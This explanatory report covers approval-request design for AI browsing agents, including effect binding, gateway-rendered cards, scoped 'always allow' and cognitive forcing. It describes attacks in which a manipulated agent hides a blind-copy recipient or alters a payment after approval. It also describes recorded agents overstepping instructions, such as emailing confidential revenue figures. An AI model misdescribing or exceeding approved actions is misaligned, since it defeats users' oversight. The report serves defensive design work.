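The request should also show alternatives. With only "Yes" and "No", the user has to accept the data sharing or give up the newsletter. A third button, "Subscribe without sharing", gives back some of the control that people lost when they could only approve or skip, and should reduce the number of abandoned tasks. This button will sometimes fail, because the software may not be able to determine whether the box is optional until it unticks the box and submits the form.

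The request can then flag that the site had already ticked the box. This is meant for users who see the box but assume the agent had a reason to leave it ticked, which is a form of automation bias. Software can check whether the box was ticked when the page loaded, but judging whether the site meant to deceive anyone is much harder. The request is therefore more reliable if it reports only how the box was set.

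Finally, the request should show whether the user can undo the step. A user who cancels a newsletter, for example, still can't take back an email address that an advertiser already has. Knowing which steps are reversible lets someone with many requests focus on the ones with lasting effects, which limits the damage from approval fatigue. A site's promise of "cancel any time" is weak evidence that the user can undo a step, because the site may put several screens in the way of cancelling.

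The rebuilt request might look like this:

If an agent wants to subscribe a user to a creator's free newsletter, the request for approval should show that a box the site had already ticked would let the creator share the user's email address with advertisers. The user should be able to choose between subscribing without sharing, subscribing and sharing, and not subscribing. The request should also show that the agent has not opened the terms or privacy policy, and that the user can cancel the subscription later but can't take back data once it is shared.

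No study has tested this whole request. The evidence covers parts of it, mostly with agents that send emails or edit files.

### Tying approval to the exact effect

The description of the effect protects the user only if it is true and the agent then does what it describes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes one remedy for false descriptions and another for agents that do something other than what was described.

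Effect binding ties the user's approval to the exact action that is carried out. Without it, a manipulated agent could get approval to pay a shop $12 and then pay someone else $120. In the researchers' design, the agent sends each proposed action to a gateway, a separate program it can't alter. The gateway turns the action into a standard description that includes every recipient, amount and other detail. It then computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those details change. When the user approves, their phone signs a code based on that digest. The gateway then carries out the description it has stored, and only once. If the agent comes back with different details, the gateway rejects them.

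Trusted rendering controls what the user sees before approving an action. The gateway produces the approval card from the stored description, so the agent can't leave anything out. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. The agent's account of the email mentions only the boss, but the title of the gateway's card lists both recipients. The agent can add an explanation, which the card keeps collapsed and labels as untrusted.

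The approvers in the tests were all simulated people or language models. Four kinds of scripted attack that changed or reused an action after approval succeeded every time against approvals without binding and never against the full design.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 609 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. In each, the agent presented the attacker's action as the user's, and a simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time when the gateway wrote it. The attacks in that 3% used actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval. On 97 harmless tasks, the design required an average of 0.75 approvals per task, with averages from 0.3 to 1.6 for different groups of tasks.

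The 3% is a best case, because this simulated approver never overlooked a difference. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. It let through 54% of the attacks even with the gateway's card, and 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. If some people also rely on the agent's explanation, a card without it would be safer.

Fifteen language models caught 30% of a smaller set of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the gateway's card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, compared with none when shown the description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals. Excluding those, the rate would have been about 2%, but a card that shows more still gives the approver more to object to.

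Websites are a harder case than email. An agent that sends an email has to specify the recipients, so the gateway can list them. A click on "Subscribe" includes no such details, and its effect depends on the form around it. Software could list what the form is about to send, including the data-sharing consent. Kodathala and colleagues mention a related design, the Verifiable Action Card, which is based on the browser's actual action and appears in the browser's own frame instead of on the page.

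Such a card could still miss a data-sharing clause buried in the terms, because the form may have no field for it. Binding also covers only what the browser sends. If a shop treats a purchase as the start of a subscription, the user still pays every month, even though the agent submitted exactly what they approved. Binding also doesn't stop a compromised agent from sending so many requests that a worn-down user approves a bad one. Limiting the number of requests reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

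### "Always allow", within limits

Someone who subscribes to a newsletter every week may not want to read the same approval request each time. The usual solution is an "always allow" button, but this often permits far more than the user intended. For example, a user who means to let an agent search one folder may end up letting it search every folder.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes Conleash, a system that attaches a stated scope to the approval button. The user might choose "always allow" for one file or for one folder. Conleash then classifies each later action by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. It allows actions within the approved scope and sends the user a new request for anything outside it.

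The researchers tested Conleash with 16 people and nine tasks. In six of the tasks, they compared it with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons, and each person did three with each version. In four of these six tasks, a recorded agent went beyond its instructions, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so Conleash allowed them without asking. Participants also rated both versions from 1 to 5 on four statements. The researchers compared each person's two ratings using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits small samples and ranked answers.

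| Statement | Median with Conleash | Median with ordinary buttons | p value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorising | 5 | 4 | 0.032 |
| The requests were not too disruptive | 4 | 3 | 0.005 |
| I could decide quickly | 4 | 3 | 0.013 |
| Later actions stayed within what I intended | 5 | 3 | under 0.001 |

These p values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, and the result for understanding would then not be significant at the usual 5% level. One of the researchers also moderated each session over video, which may have encouraged generous ratings. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash.

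Li and colleagues argue that the extra use of "always allow" was safe because Conleash asked again at the edge of each scope, which gave people a chance to step in. But they don't report how many of the excessive actions participants refused, which is the more important question.

The participants may also have been more careful than usual. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of requests, but they rarely chose the ordinary version of that option during the session.

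In the other three tasks, participants wrote their own rules in plain language, and Conleash enforced 45 of the 48. It couldn't interpret some vague rules, such as "don't touch my photos". In one of these tasks, an agent shopped for a birthday present but was not allowed to check out without permission.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Conleash detected 278 of the 291 times an agent crossed a limit, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. That comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used Conleash's own definition of a limit to count the crossings. Checking an action took about 4.7 seconds, nearly all of it for a language model to classify the action, though storing earlier results could reduce this.

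For the newsletter, a useful scope would be "free subscriptions that don't share my data". Conleash would have to read the form to apply that scope. A scope can't protect the user from manipulation within its limits. If the user always allows paper towels up to $15, a countdown timer can still steer the agent towards any pack within that limit.

### Marking the page itself

The rebuilt request mentions the ticked box in words, so the user may have to look for it on the page. Tang and colleagues suggest highlighting such elements on the live page instead of describing them in a second panel. Overlays could also show which sections the agent read, which options it considered and which warning signs it flagged or missed. They proposed this because people had struggled to follow two panels at once, but they didn't test it.

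A highlight on the box would put the warning where the user has to act. It would also help with the newsletter form if only one of six boxes on the page shared data. Deciding what to highlight is difficult. If the agent chooses, it will leave out whatever it failed to notice, and users may assume an unmarked page is safe. Some people in the HAT-Lab study came to trust the system more because it had warnings.

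Suppose an overseer catches 40% of dark patterns on pages without marks. With marks, they catch 80% of the marked ones but only 20% of the others, because they have stopped looking elsewhere. If the software marks 60 out of 100 dark patterns, the overseer catches 48 of those and 8 of the rest, or 56 in total. If it marks only 20, they catch 16 of those and 16 of the rest, or 32 in total, which is fewer than the 40 they would catch without marks. In this example, the marks help only if the software finds more than a third of the dark patterns.

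Software can avoid part of this problem by marking elements it can identify without judging anyone's intentions. It might mark every box that was ticked when the page loaded, every recurring charge and every basket item the user didn't request. This would still miss a false popularity claim, and on some pages it would mark many harmless boxes.

The page must not be able to copy or cover the marks. Otherwise, a shop could draw its own green "checked" label next to a hidden charge. The browser could guard against this by showing the number of marked elements in its own frame, so that a mismatch would be visible.

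### Making the user stop and think

An overseer can have all the right information and still press "Yes" without thinking about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) therefore suggests interrupting important approvals with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" and having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. It is a position paper, so it argues for these ideas but doesn't test them.

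*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on forcing people to think about an AI's advice. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds, but no one had to write down a reason.

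When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the three designs that slowed them down. The designs raised the rate of correct answers on these meals from 8% to 27%, less than half of the way to the 49% that people with no AI got right.

Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with immediate advice (56%) and with the slower designs (57%). Since they did much better with the slower designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%, though this is a rough estimate.

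People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, at least on the harder measure, which required both the right ingredient and its best replacement. Their score when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

A later test came closer to asking for reasons. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither. The researchers conclude that questions about assumptions worked best, without adding cognitive load. But the only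 significant difference in overreliance was between the two kinds of question, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, even though those questions did less to reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues also found that combining the two kinds may not help and could make things worse. A company that chose the questions people liked most, or added more questions, could end up with a worse approval request.

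Neither experiment involved approving an agent's clicks, where requiring a reason could easily fail. If asked why they approve the newsletter, most people would type "I want to subscribe", which is true but has nothing to do with the box. A question about the effect, such as "May this creator share your email address?", makes them decide about the sharing itself and takes one click to answer.

Recording a view in advance also suits shopping, because the user has to instruct the agent anyway. If they specify "one pack, no subscription, don't share my data" at the start, they make those decisions before any page can influence them. Software can then compare the form with the instruction.

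### More information, less to read

The rebuilt request may be too long for people to read. It has about 60 words, ten times as many as the original. At four words a second, it takes 15 seconds to read, compared with one or two for the original. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, longer requests helped people catch more unsafe actions but took about twice as long.

The best way to shorten the request is to remove a decision from it. If the user hasn't agreed to share data, the software can untick the data-sharing box before asking for approval. The request then becomes "Subscribe to this creator's newsletter (free), without sharing your data?", which takes about three seconds to read. The user needs the longer version only if the site rejects the form with the box unticked.

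When the user still has a decision to make, the request can show only where the result differs from the instruction. A user who asked for one pack of paper towels needs to see "2 packs in basket, you asked for 1", not a list of everything that went as planned. Simple checks can find these differences without a language model, so they take little compute and are hard to manipulate.

The software can also combine related steps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent complete a unit of work and then showing all its changes together. When the agent is shopping, the user could review the basket, the delivery address and any consent boxes in one request instead of three. This works only if the agent has not yet submitted anything that matters. If the site collects consent on its second page and payment on its fourth, a single review at the end comes after the agent has already submitted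 the consent.

Leaving the wrong details out of an approval request can let attacks through. Kodathala and colleagues gave a simulated approver, which sometimes overlooked things, a card that showed only the payee and the amount. The approver let through 20% of the attacks with this card, compared with 6% with the full card, because the shorter card never showed an extra email recipient or an altered message. If something must be cut, it is better to cut the agent's explanation than a fact about what the action would do. The full details can go behind a link, as long as the card itself shows everything that would change the user's answer.

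### How to test a request

Planted requests could help tell fatigue from trust. They could also show which design works best if researchers gave different people different versions of a request for the same actions by the same agent. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break or retraining.

Each planted page would need a harmless version for comparison. For example, the newsletter form would appear once with the data-sharing box already ticked and once with it clear. Someone who refuses both is rejecting newsletters rather than catching the manipulation. The test should also include manipulations that the request can't reveal, such as a clause in the terms, to find out whether a detailed request makes people less careful about what it leaves out.

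The researchers would then record how many manipulations people catch, how many harmless tasks they stop, and how long they take. A catch should count in full only if the user avoids the harm and still gets the newsletter. The time should include getting back to what the user was doing before.

The table compares three designs over 1,000 requests, 20 of them manipulated. All the inputs are invented. Each missed manipulation costs the user $50, each harmless task that gets stopped costs $5, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour.

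| Request | Catch rate | Manipulations missed | Harmless tasks stopped | Seconds for each request | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes/No" only | 20% | 16 | 1% | 4 | $882 |
| Full details | 70% | 6 | 8% | 20 | $859 |
| Differences only | 60% | 8 | 3% | 8 | $614 |

The full request catches the most manipulations but is hardly cheaper overall than the bare one, because people take longer to review it and stop many good tasks. If 5 of the 1,000 requests were manipulated, the bare request would be the cheapest at $283, compared with $316 for the request showing the differences and $640 for the full one. The best design therefore depends on how often the agent brings its user a manipulated page.

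A useful test has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 95 responses to planted manipulations for each design, and more if the same people gave several responses each. In the Conleash study, the agent went too far in only about 32 of the tasks that participants completed with each version.

Planted manipulations can also cause problems in a product that people use every day. If they all look alike, users will learn to spot the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff.
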